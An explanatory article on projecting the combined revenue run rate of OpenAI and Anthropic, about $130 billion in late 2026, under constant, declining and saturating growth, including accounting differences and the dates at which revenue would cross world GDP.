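# Projecting the Revenue of Frontier AI Companies: Constant Growth, Declining Growth and Saturation, Measured Against World GDP

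## Run rates, GDP and the idea of projecting one towards the other

Projecting the revenue of frontier AI companies means taking what the developers of the most capable AI models earn now and extending it under an assumption about growth. In late 2026, two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together earning at a rate of about $130 billion a year. That is roughly a thousandth of world GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The figure had at least tripled in each year from 2024 to 2026. If it kept tripling, the two companies' revenue would equal world GDP in under seven years. The calculation is useful even to people who don't expect that outcome, because it gives a rough date by which growth must have slowed or the world economy must have changed a great deal.

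### The companies

"Frontier" here means the leading edge of capability at a given time. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public databases on the industry, writes on its page *Leading AI companies* that only "a handful of companies and research labs" work there. According to Epoch AI, the developers with the most resources are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta.

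Of these, OpenAI and Anthropic make the most sense to follow, because models are their main business and they earn most of the revenue that goes to dedicated model developers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts every other dedicated developer below $1 billion a year. In spring 2026, the news site The Information tallied the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, and the two companies took 89% of it, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. That share somewhat overstates their dominance because the tally left out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, as the DigitalToday reporter Hwang noted. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI. The estimate includes income from advertising and cloud services.

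The sum of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue leaves out Google, whose AI lab also competes at the frontier, because outsiders cannot easily separate the lab's income from the rest of the company's. When Epoch AI tried to do so for the end of 2024, it had to use proxies such as visits to Google's pages for software developers, and to assume that each visit brought in about as much money as a visit to the equivalent pages at OpenAI or Anthropic. A sum of the two better-documented figures is easier to track over time than one that includes such a guess, but it falls short of the whole market. The research firm Exponential View, whose estimate You and Bye cite, put the revenue of the entire generative AI industry at around $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing money counted twice.

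Adding the two companies' revenues together also removes a distortion. Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and overtook it, so some of its growth may be revenue taken from OpenAI. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude raises Anthropic's growth but barely changes the total.

### Measuring revenue and its growth

*Run rate*, or annualized revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion. Epoch AI defines annualized revenue the same way and distinguishes it from annual recurring revenue, which companies also publish.

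Run rates suit companies whose annual revenue figures are out of date almost as soon as they publish them. Anthropic took in $33 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint, the Indian business daily, yet in November the company gave its run rate as $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). The two numbers are compatible, because the run rate of a company that triples smoothly every year is about 1.6 times its revenue over the past twelve months and a little over half its revenue over the next twelve.

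The *combined run rate* is the sum of OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November, a figure that also appears in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives $131 billion, or about $130 billion.

A *growth multiple* is the factor by which revenue grows in a year. OpenAI's run rate went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, a multiple of about three, written 3x. Tripling is growth of 200%, not 300%. Growth over part of a year must be converted to an annual multiple. You and Bye put the combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. That is 3.5x in about seven and a half months, or about 7.5x over a full year at the same pace.

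The *continuous growth rate* is the natural logarithm of the growth multiple, so for 3x it is ln 3, or 1.10. It measures how fast revenue is growing at a given instant. A combined run rate of $130 billion with a continuous rate of 1.10 is growing at a pace of about $143 billion a year at that moment. Over twelve months at that rate, it rises by $260 billion, because each month's growth builds on a larger base. Continuous rates make fading growth much easier to describe because the rates for successive periods can be added instead of multiplied. For example, a year of tripling followed by a year of doubling gives 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6.

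*Doubling time* is the time revenue takes to double at its current growth rate. It equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two) divided by the continuous growth rate, so revenue that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months.

| Growth multiple | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 0.05 | 14 years |
| 1.25x | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
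| 4x | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

The 1.25x row roughly matches the recent growth of the largest technology companies, which You and Bye put at 20% to 30% a year.

*Nominal GDP* is the value added by all production in a year, at current prices. Inflation therefore counts towards its growth. If an economy produces 3% more and its prices rise 2%, nominal GDP grows by about 5%. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so it is smaller than revenue, and comparisons between revenue and GDP need care. World GDP in 2025 was $118 trillion, a World Bank figure that Mint compared with the numbers in Anthropic's prospectus. Growth of 5% a year, the rate that all the worked projections assume, takes it to about $124 trillion in 2026.

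### Why steady growth makes a straight line

On an ordinary chart, revenue that triples every year makes a curve that gets steeper each year. Starting from $130 billion, it reaches $390 billion after one year, $1.17 trillion after two and $3.51 trillion after three, so the yearly increases are $260 billion, $780 billion and $2.34 trillion. The chart is hard to read because the latest year makes all the earlier ones look small.

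A logarithmic scale spaces the vertical axis by multiplication. The distance from $100 billion to $1 trillion is the same as the distance from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, since each is a factor of ten. Tripling then covers the same height wherever it starts, a little under half of a tenfold step. In symbols, if revenue starts at R₀ and grows by a multiple g each year, then after t years

R = R₀ × gᵗ, and so log R = log R₀ + t × log g.

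The second equation describes a straight line with slope log g. On a logarithmic chart, constant growth therefore appears as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper line, and a slowdown as a bend towards the horizontal. This is why forecasters usually use a logarithmic chart to check whether AI revenue is still on trend.

World GDP growing at 5% a year is also a straight line on this chart, but a nearly flat one. It is now about 950 times the combined run rate, or almost three tenfold steps above it. Six triplings would multiply revenue by 729, bringing it to about $95 trillion at the end of 2032, when world GDP would be about $166 trillion. A seventh would bring revenue to $284 trillion, compared with $174 trillion for GDP, so the lines would cross during 2033.

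You and Bye calculate that if revenue triples every year, it grows about tenfold every two years, so it would take about six years to grow a thousandfold and match world GDP. They describe the calculation as done "very naively" and do not offer it as a forecast. They conclude that either growth slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy by then. The trend would come under strain well before revenue matched GDP. If it continues, they estimate, the leading labs will match the largest technology companies in one to two years, and in less than four their annual revenue will equal the amount world GDP currently grows each year.

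### Three ways to draw the line

A constant-growth projection, or naive exponential, keeps the growth multiple fixed, so revenue follows a straight line on a log scale. A growth-decay model lets the growth rate fall over time, so the line bends gradually and the revenue eventually reached depends on how growth slows. A logistic model follows an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling on annual revenue, which the forecaster chooses or estimates beforehand.

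Constant-growth, declining-growth and saturation models can all fit the same few years of revenue history tolerably well. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential, and a growth rate that has only begun to fall is hard to tell from a noisy constant one. The choice between the models therefore depends mostly on arguments about the AI business and the economy, and much less on how well each fits past revenue.

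### Why forecasters watch the number

The phrase "AI's most important number" is You and Bye's judgment, and Epoch AI attaches a notice to the newsletter that its posts do not necessarily reflect the organization's views. You and Bye first argue that revenue is evidence of usefulness. In August 2026 customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models. Test scores cannot provide the same evidence, since a model can do well on a test that no customer cares about. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gave a similar reason for collecting the figures, which is that revenue and usage track AI's current effect on the world.

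Revenue also contributes to further progress. It pays for computing capacity and attracts investors who pay for more. More capacity helps to produce better models, which bring in more revenue, a cycle that You and Bye call the compute feedback loop. If the loop is strong, a year of high revenue growth is evidence about the capability of later models as well as demand for current ones.

Earlier technology companies grew quickly, saturated their markets and slowed down. According to You and Bye, each further quarter of very fast growth is evidence that AI may be on a different path, and a clear slowdown would be evidence against this.

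Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, prefers to track token volume rather than revenue. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and that software developers pay for by the million. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, he argues that OpenAI has priced its tokens lower and is gaining a larger share of token volume. The argument suits Khosla, who was explaining away a rival's lead in sales. But revenue does have a weakness as a measure, because an AI company that halves its prices can supply more useful work and report less revenue.

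The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue for a more specific purpose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They use the term for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They had earlier relied on the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. In August 2026 they added two methods, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that extrapolates revenue.

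In its revenue method, the AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's run rate to a general index of model capability, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It then projects the index forward, rather than revenue itself, and guesses how much the leading company would be earning when an Automated Coder arrived. Capability has lately risen by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expect a slowdown soon and set the current rate at 5x to 7x a year. They give the most weight to a different method, based on programmer speedup, partly because the speedup an Automated Coder would imply is clearer than the revenue it would imply.

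The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he supplied the guesses for each method, and the group concedes that its members may have unintentionally leaned towards the views they already held. The final forecasts, which also include each person's own adjustments, differed a good deal, with median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

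By November the group had moved to much earlier dates, mostly for reasons other than revenue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged it likely that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace. None of the simple extrapolations listed in the update uses revenue.

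Revenue can also support slower forecasts. An earlier essay on Epoch AI's site estimated that current revenue growth, if it continued without slowing, would point to the full automation of remote work in about ten years, and gave that outcome only about a 30% chance.

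## What the companies earn and how the figure is calculated

OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, according to You and Bye. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023. By late 2026 their combined run rate had reached about $130 billion. Most of the figures in between come from press reports of investor documents or company leaders' remarks. They also mix two accounting methods, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently.

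### The revenue series since 2023

The table gives run rates in billions of dollars.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 0.21 | | |
| October 2023 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Start of 2024 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5 to 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| August 2025 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| March to April 2026 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| May 2026 | | 47 | |
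| End of July to August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October (Anthropic) and November (OpenAI) 2026 | 50 | 81 | 131 |

Epoch AI collected most of the company figures up to August 2025. The combined figures for the start of each year, spring 2026 and August 2026 come from You and Bye, and the other combined figures are simple sums. OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion two months later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April at $30 billion. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and passed $65 billion by the end of July, a figure that also appears in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

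None of these numbers is exact. When Epoch AI modelled the reports from 2023 to early 2025, it allowed for an error of about 30% either way in the revenue and about two weeks in the date. Epoch AI's own pages give different figures for OpenAI at the end of 2023. An older table has $1.6 billion, as do Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, but *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) has $2 billion. You and Bye's combined figure of $2.1 billion seems to use the higher number. With the lower one, the combined run rate would have grown about 3.8x in 2024 instead of 3.1x. An error of that size matters much more for one year's growth than for the whole series, which rose about sixtyfold in under three years.

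### How Anthropic turns four weeks into a year

Companies that plan to sell shares to the public in the United States first file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC accepted the second amendment to Anthropic's S-1 on November 10, 2026. Ehsan reports that Anthropic stated a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31 in this amendment, after leaving the figure blank in the previous one.

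Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts because some customers pay for the amount of Claude they use and others pay a fixed monthly subscription. For usage, it adds up the fees of the last 28 days and multiplies the total by 13. Twenty-eight days is exactly four weeks, so every window contains the same number of weekends, and thirteen windows make 364 days. For subscriptions, it multiplies one month's fees by 12, then adds the two results. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, had already quoted the same formula in May from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews.

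The split between usage and subscriptions in October 2026 can only be illustrated, here by assuming the same mix as in 2025. That year, usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions brought in $789 million, about 17% of revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). With that mix, Anthropic would have collected about $5.16 billion in usage fees over the 28 days, which multiplied by 13 gives $67.1 billion, and about $1.16 billion in subscriptions over the month, which multiplied by 12 gives $13.9 billion. The annualized total is $81 billion.

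Usage fees are the less stable part, since customers can cut them from one week to the next. Each extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. Anthropic warns in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast and that holidays can affect it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that the figure also comes from internal data that no outside party has verified.

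OpenAI similarly adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. In 2024, Palazzolo and colleagues defined OpenAI's figure more simply, as the past month's revenue times twelve.

The run rate can also include revenue from customers who break Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, Mint reports, and they probably include rival AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. For January to September, that comes to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion, according to *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, an article on the Russian news site Sostav. The violations it lists are reselling access without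 permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, including Russia. Anthropic collects these customers' payments until it finds and blocks them.

The same share of the October run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Blocking all of these customers at once would remove about half of the run rate Anthropic added in October, though some would presumably return under new accounts.

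### Checking the run rate against reported revenue

Reported revenue is what a company earned in a past period, counted under standard accounting rules. Anthropic reported $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion a year, well short of $81 billion.

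Most of the gap comes from timing. A quarter's revenue reflects the average pace over three months, which for a growing company is roughly the pace in the middle of the quarter. Third-quarter revenue should therefore be compared with the run rate in mid-August. That was between the $65 billion of late July and the $71 billion that Ehsan calculates for September 30, so it was close to the $68 billion from the accounts. The second-quarter figures are also close, with revenue that annualizes to $46 billion and a run rate of $47 billion in May.

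This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's run rate accurately reflects recent sales, at least up to September. The October figure is harder to check until the company reports its fourth quarter.

Full-year revenue lags much further behind. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a news article published after the company's stock-market debut. Its run rate at the end of 2025 was already $9 billion. In the twelve months to September 2026 its revenue was $35 billion, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). The run rate at the end of that period was twice as high. A projection that starts from the run rate avoids this lag but is affected by the noise in a single month's revenue.

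### Sales through cloud partners

Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a cloud sale, the provider bills the customer and keeps a fee. Anthropic uses *gross* accounting, which counts the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense. Under *net* accounting, revenue is only what remains after the fee. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $16, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $84, but profit is the same.

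The method a company uses depends largely on whether it is the "principal" in the sale. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate and has told investors that Anthropic's approach inflates revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters. McKenna thinks that neither method is necessarily wrong and that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

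For Anthropic, the effect is modest. About $2.16 billion of its 2025 sales, or 47%, went through cloud marketplaces, and Reuters calculates that it paid roughly $351 million in fees on them, or about 16%. Subtracting the fees would have lowered 2025 revenue by 7.6%, which fits the range of 6% to 10% that a person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios. A reduction in that range would take $5 billion to $8 billion off the $81 billion run rate and bring the combined figure to around $125 billion. If revenue tripled every year, it would make up the difference in a little over two weeks.

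Gross accounting also slightly exaggerates Anthropic's growth, because the share of its sales made through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. If the fee was 16% throughout, this added about 6% to revenue growth over the two years, during which revenue grew more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's figures caused much more confusion. *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* (Hu and Singh, September 29, 2026) reported that, according to a source, OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Shares of Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, rose 5.3%. Less than two weeks later, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI's figure for the same month was almost $50 billion, and AI-related shares fell.

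The higher number came from investors trying to make OpenAI's revenue comparable to Anthropic's. They had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to include the full value of cloud sales, which gave $40 billion for August, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which relays a Financial Times report. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to the $40 billion and got roughly $70 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

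Accounting may not be the whole explanation. If the 70% growth started at the beginning of July, as Hu and Singh reported, applying it to an August figure counts several weeks of growth twice. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives a run rate of about $29 billion at the start of July. A smooth rise from there to $50 billion would have brought in about $9.7 billion over the quarter, close to the $10 billion that *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports. The $50 billion figure therefore fits OpenAI's accounts and is the one to use.

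It is unclear how much OpenAI's reported revenue would rise under Anthropic's method. Reuters says OpenAI leaves out sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while You and Bye say it counts the share it receives from the provider. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion to Anthropic's $81 billion mixes a net figure with a gross one, and no public number allows an exact correction.

### The slowdown in 2026

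Anthropic's reported revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Some reports, including Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, give 145% and 45%. The 45% figure matches the preliminary third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Anthropic gave investors in October (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

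These rates give very different yearly multiples. Growth of 144% a quarter multiplies revenue by about 36 over a year (2.44⁴), while growth of 47% a quarter multiplies it by about 4.6 (1.47⁴). The next table gives the yearly multiple for each quarter since early 2025, based on the annualized quarterly revenue in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site about forecasts for the company in 2027.

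| Quarter | Revenue × 4 ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly multiple at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.5 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 3.1 | 107% | 18x |
| Q3 2025 | 5.5 | 77% | 10x |
| Q4 2025 | 8.2 | 49% | 4.9x |
| Q1 2026 | 18.9 | 130% | 28x |
| Q2 2026 | 46.2 | 144% | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | 67.8 | 47% | 4.6x |

Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but it had been almost as slow in the last quarter of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table. A projection from the 4.9x annual pace at the end of 2025 would have put annualized revenue at about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (8.2 × 4.9^0.75), less than half the actual $68 billion.

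Growth rates measured over shorter windows are even less stable. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, a pace of about 1.7x a year. In October it rose 14%, to $81 billion, a pace of 4.9x a year. Converting a month's growth to a yearly rate means raising it to the twelfth power, which magnifies anything unusual about that month. If October's growth had been 10%, the yearly multiple would have been 3.1x. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up about 12x from the same quarter a year earlier.

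Mowshowitz blames the weak third quarter on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', mentions claims that usage dips seasonally, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so a poorly received release can quickly hurt revenue. Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, Ehsan reports.

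OpenAI's slowdown came later. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and had barely changed by the end of November, when it was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The people who described this to the Wall Street Journal attributed the slowdown largely to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, after a surge in sales when GPT-6 came out in September.

OpenAI's run rate had also stalled earlier in the year. In April it was around $25 billion, about the same as at the end of February, and Semafor reported that this implied growth of only 19% for 2026. That calculation assumed the run rate would stay flat for the rest of the year, but it had doubled by the end of September. Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting plateau, though a second stall within a year, at a company that had been tripling annually, makes slower growth more likely.

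Growth in the combined run rate slowed too. The run rate rose from $30 billion to $55 billion in the first quarter, a pace of about 11x a year, and then to $105 billion in around four months, a pace of about 7x. You and Bye, who noticed the first part of this slowdown in August, caution that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take such calculations literally. From the end of July to the end of October, the run rate rose from $105 billion to $131 billion, a pace of about 2.4x. That is probably too low, because the August total seems to include the grossed-up figure for OpenAI. If OpenAI's run rate was about $35 billion at the end of July, as smooth growth over the quarter implies, the pace is close to 3x.

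### One company or the combined figure

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers, and switching is easy. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a post sharply critical of OpenAI, describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share was about 20% in January, rose to nearly 60% in the weeks after the GPT-6 launch, and then fell back to the mid-30s. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so the swings across the whole market were surely smaller.

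A few large buyers can have a similar effect. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters, and many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract. If either of those two customers had moved all its spending to OpenAI, Anthropic's revenue would have been 12% lower and the combined total would have stayed the same.

The combined series is also steadier over short periods because its growth rate is an average of the two companies' rates, weighted by revenue, and so always lies between them. In October, Anthropic grew at a pace of 4.9x a year and OpenAI at roughly 1x, or almost no growth. Their combined revenue rose from about $121 billion to $131 billion, a pace of 2.6x a year.

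The advantage of combining the companies' revenue is less obvious over longer periods. Anthropic's run rate grew about 9x in 2025 and 9x again in the first ten months of 2026, which looks more regular than the combined series. But Anthropic can win over OpenAI's customers only once. The combined figure is the better guide to how much the world spends on frontier AI.

Adding the two companies together distorts the growth trend, because the total can speed up even when neither company does, as the faster-growing one makes up more of it each year. Suppose that from the start of 2024 Anthropic had grown 10x a year and OpenAI 3x, close to the rates that Epoch AI has fitted to each. If Anthropic had started at $0.1 billion and OpenAI at $2 billion, their combined run rate would have gone from $2.1 billion to $7 billion, $28 billion and then $154 billion, with yearly multiples of 3.3x, 4x and 5.5x.

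The actual series has a similar shape, with 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. Some of the acceleration that You and Bye call "astonishing" may therefore come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. That share has risen from about 5% at the start of 2024 to 62% now, so a slowdown at Anthropic would lower combined growth far more than it would have two years ago.

The total also misses customers who leave both companies. Open models, which anyone can download and run, tend to be cheap. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, they processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, so the shift was much larger in text than in money.

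## Projecting at a constant growth rate

To make a constant-growth projection, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of past revenue, reads the growth multiple off the slope, and extends the line.

### Fitting the line

The line is ln R = a + b × t, where R is revenue, t is time in years, and a and b are constants to fit. The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the data. The slope b is the continuous growth rate, and eᵇ is the annual growth multiple. Because the gaps are between logarithms, a 10% miss counts the same in 2024, when revenue was small, as in 2026. A fit to the dollar figures would depend almost entirely on the latest year.

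The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $130 billion at the end of that year. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these four figures has a slope of 1.39, which corresponds to a growth multiple of 4.0x a year. The line gives $122 billion for the end of 2026, 6% below the actual figure, and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in log revenue (R² = 0.996).

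A close fit to a straight line on a log scale is weak evidence for constant growth, because almost any series that climbs this steeply will have one. If a company's revenue grew 5x in one year, 4x in the next and 3x in the third, its growth would clearly be slowing, yet a straight line fitted to its four data points on a log scale would have an R² of 0.993.

The projection also depends on whether the forecaster adds the companies' revenues together before or after fitting growth rates. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4x a year and Anthropic's 10x. If they grew at those rates from $50 billion and $80 billion respectively, together they would earn $8.6 trillion a year by the end of 2028. Fitting their combined revenue instead gives a growth rate of 4.0x a year and annual revenue of $2.1 trillion by the same date. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic, whose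 revenue in the separate projections would be about 14 times OpenAI's by then, so the $8.6 trillion total is doubtful if that ratio is.

Most of the projections below use 3x, which is close to the combined pace in late 2026 and slower than the three-year average.

### Epoch AI's estimates and their intervals

Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each company's run rate, starting from the date when each first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's growth multiple came out at 3.4x, with a 90% interval of 3.3x to 3.6x. Anthropic's came out at 10x, with an interval of 8x to 12x. The R² values were 0.99 and 0.98. The two lines met in August 2026 at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. (Anthropic actually took the lead in April 2026, inside the interval.)

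A few months earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI had tested whether a single growth rate could describe OpenAI's revenue history. It compared a model with one constant rate against a model whose rate changes once, on whatever date fits the data best. The second model always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so Epoch AI scored both with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra number. With 20 data points, for example, a model with two extra numbers scores better only if it makes the observed data more than 20 times as probable.

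The model with two growth rates performed best, with the rate changing at the end of 2023. Between March and December of that year, OpenAI's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 13.8x, with an interval of 9.5x to 20x. From then until August 2025 it grew 3.2x a year, with an interval of 3.0x to 3.4x. Epoch AI estimated these intervals by bootstrapping. It drew 5,000 random samples of the data points, with repeats allowed, and refit the line to each one to see how much the slope varied.

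The lowest growth rate in the 2023 interval was 9.5x, but revenue grew at 3.2x over the following nineteen months. Bootstrapping only resamples existing data points, so it cannot account for a change in the growth rate after the last one. Epoch AI writes that its 2026 intervals reflect only the statistical noise in the data and are not "all-things-considered forecasts".

The 2026 analysis itself shows the problem. When Epoch AI allowed Anthropic's growth rate to change once, the change fell in July 2025, and revenue then grew 7x a year, below the 8x to 12x interval. This fit was moderately better supported than constant growth, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. The companies' own plans assumed even slower growth, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for about 2.2x in 2026 and Anthropic projecting 4x or less.

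Narrow intervals also ignore how surprises accumulate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models technology costs as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and each shock has a permanent effect. The same reasoning applies to revenue. A line fit with independent noise assumes instead that revenue returns to the line after a bad quarter. The random walk seems closer to the truth for AI companies, because a company that loses a customer also loses that customer's future spending.

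In a random walk, the forecast error has two sources. The forecaster has estimated the drift from limited data, and that mistake grows in proportion to the horizon. The random shocks also accumulate, roughly with the square root of the horizon. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and n is the number of yearly changes in the data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/n).

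The combined run rate has only three yearly changes, with multiples of 3.1x, 4.6x and 4.3x. The standard deviation of their logarithms is about 0.21. Five years ahead, the formula gives a standard error of 0.78 in log revenue, or a factor of 2.2 either way. The 90% interval is much wider, roughly a factor of ten either way, because K is estimated from only three changes. At 4.0x a year, the central projection for the end of 2031 is about $130 trillion, with an interval from about $13 trillion to $1,300 trillion. Even this range assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes.

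### When the lines would cross

The crossing date follows from four numbers. Let R be revenue now, G world GDP now, m the growth multiple of revenue and g the yearly growth of GDP. After T years, revenue is R × mᵀ and world GDP is G × (1 + g)ᵀ. The lines cross when

R × mᵀ = G × (1 + g)ᵀ.

Dividing both sides by R and by (1 + g)ᵀ, then taking logarithms, gives

T × (ln m − ln(1 + g)) = ln(G/R),

and therefore

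T = ln(G/R) / (ln m − ln(1 + g)).

The numerator is the gap between the two lines on a logarithmic chart, and the denominator is how much the gap closes each year. With revenue at $130 billion and world GDP at $124 trillion, G/R is about 954, and its natural logarithm is 6.86. If revenue triples every year and GDP grows 5%, the gap closes by 1.10 − 0.05 = 1.05 a year. Dividing 6.86 by 1.05 gives 6.5 years, so the lines cross in mid-2033.

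The next table gives the combined run rate at the end of each year, in trillions of dollars, for four growth multiples.

| Growth multiple | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Years to crossing | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 10.6 | August 2037 |
| 3x | 0.39 | 1.17 | 3.51 | 10.5 | 6.5 | July 2033 |
| 4.1x | 0.53 | 2.19 | 8.96 | 36.7 | 5.0 | January 2032 |
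| 10x | 1.3 | 13 | 130 | 1,300 | 3.0 | January 2030 |
| World GDP | 130 | 137 | 143 | 151 | | |

The 10x row ends at nearly nine times world GDP, which is a fair indication of how long anyone should expect 10x to last.

Crossing dates depend only weakly on the starting figure. The next table shows the years to crossing if current revenue were a tenth of its actual level or ten times as high.

| Starting revenue | 2x | 3x | 4.1x | 10x |
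|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | 14.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| $130 billion | 10.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| $1.3 trillion | 7.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

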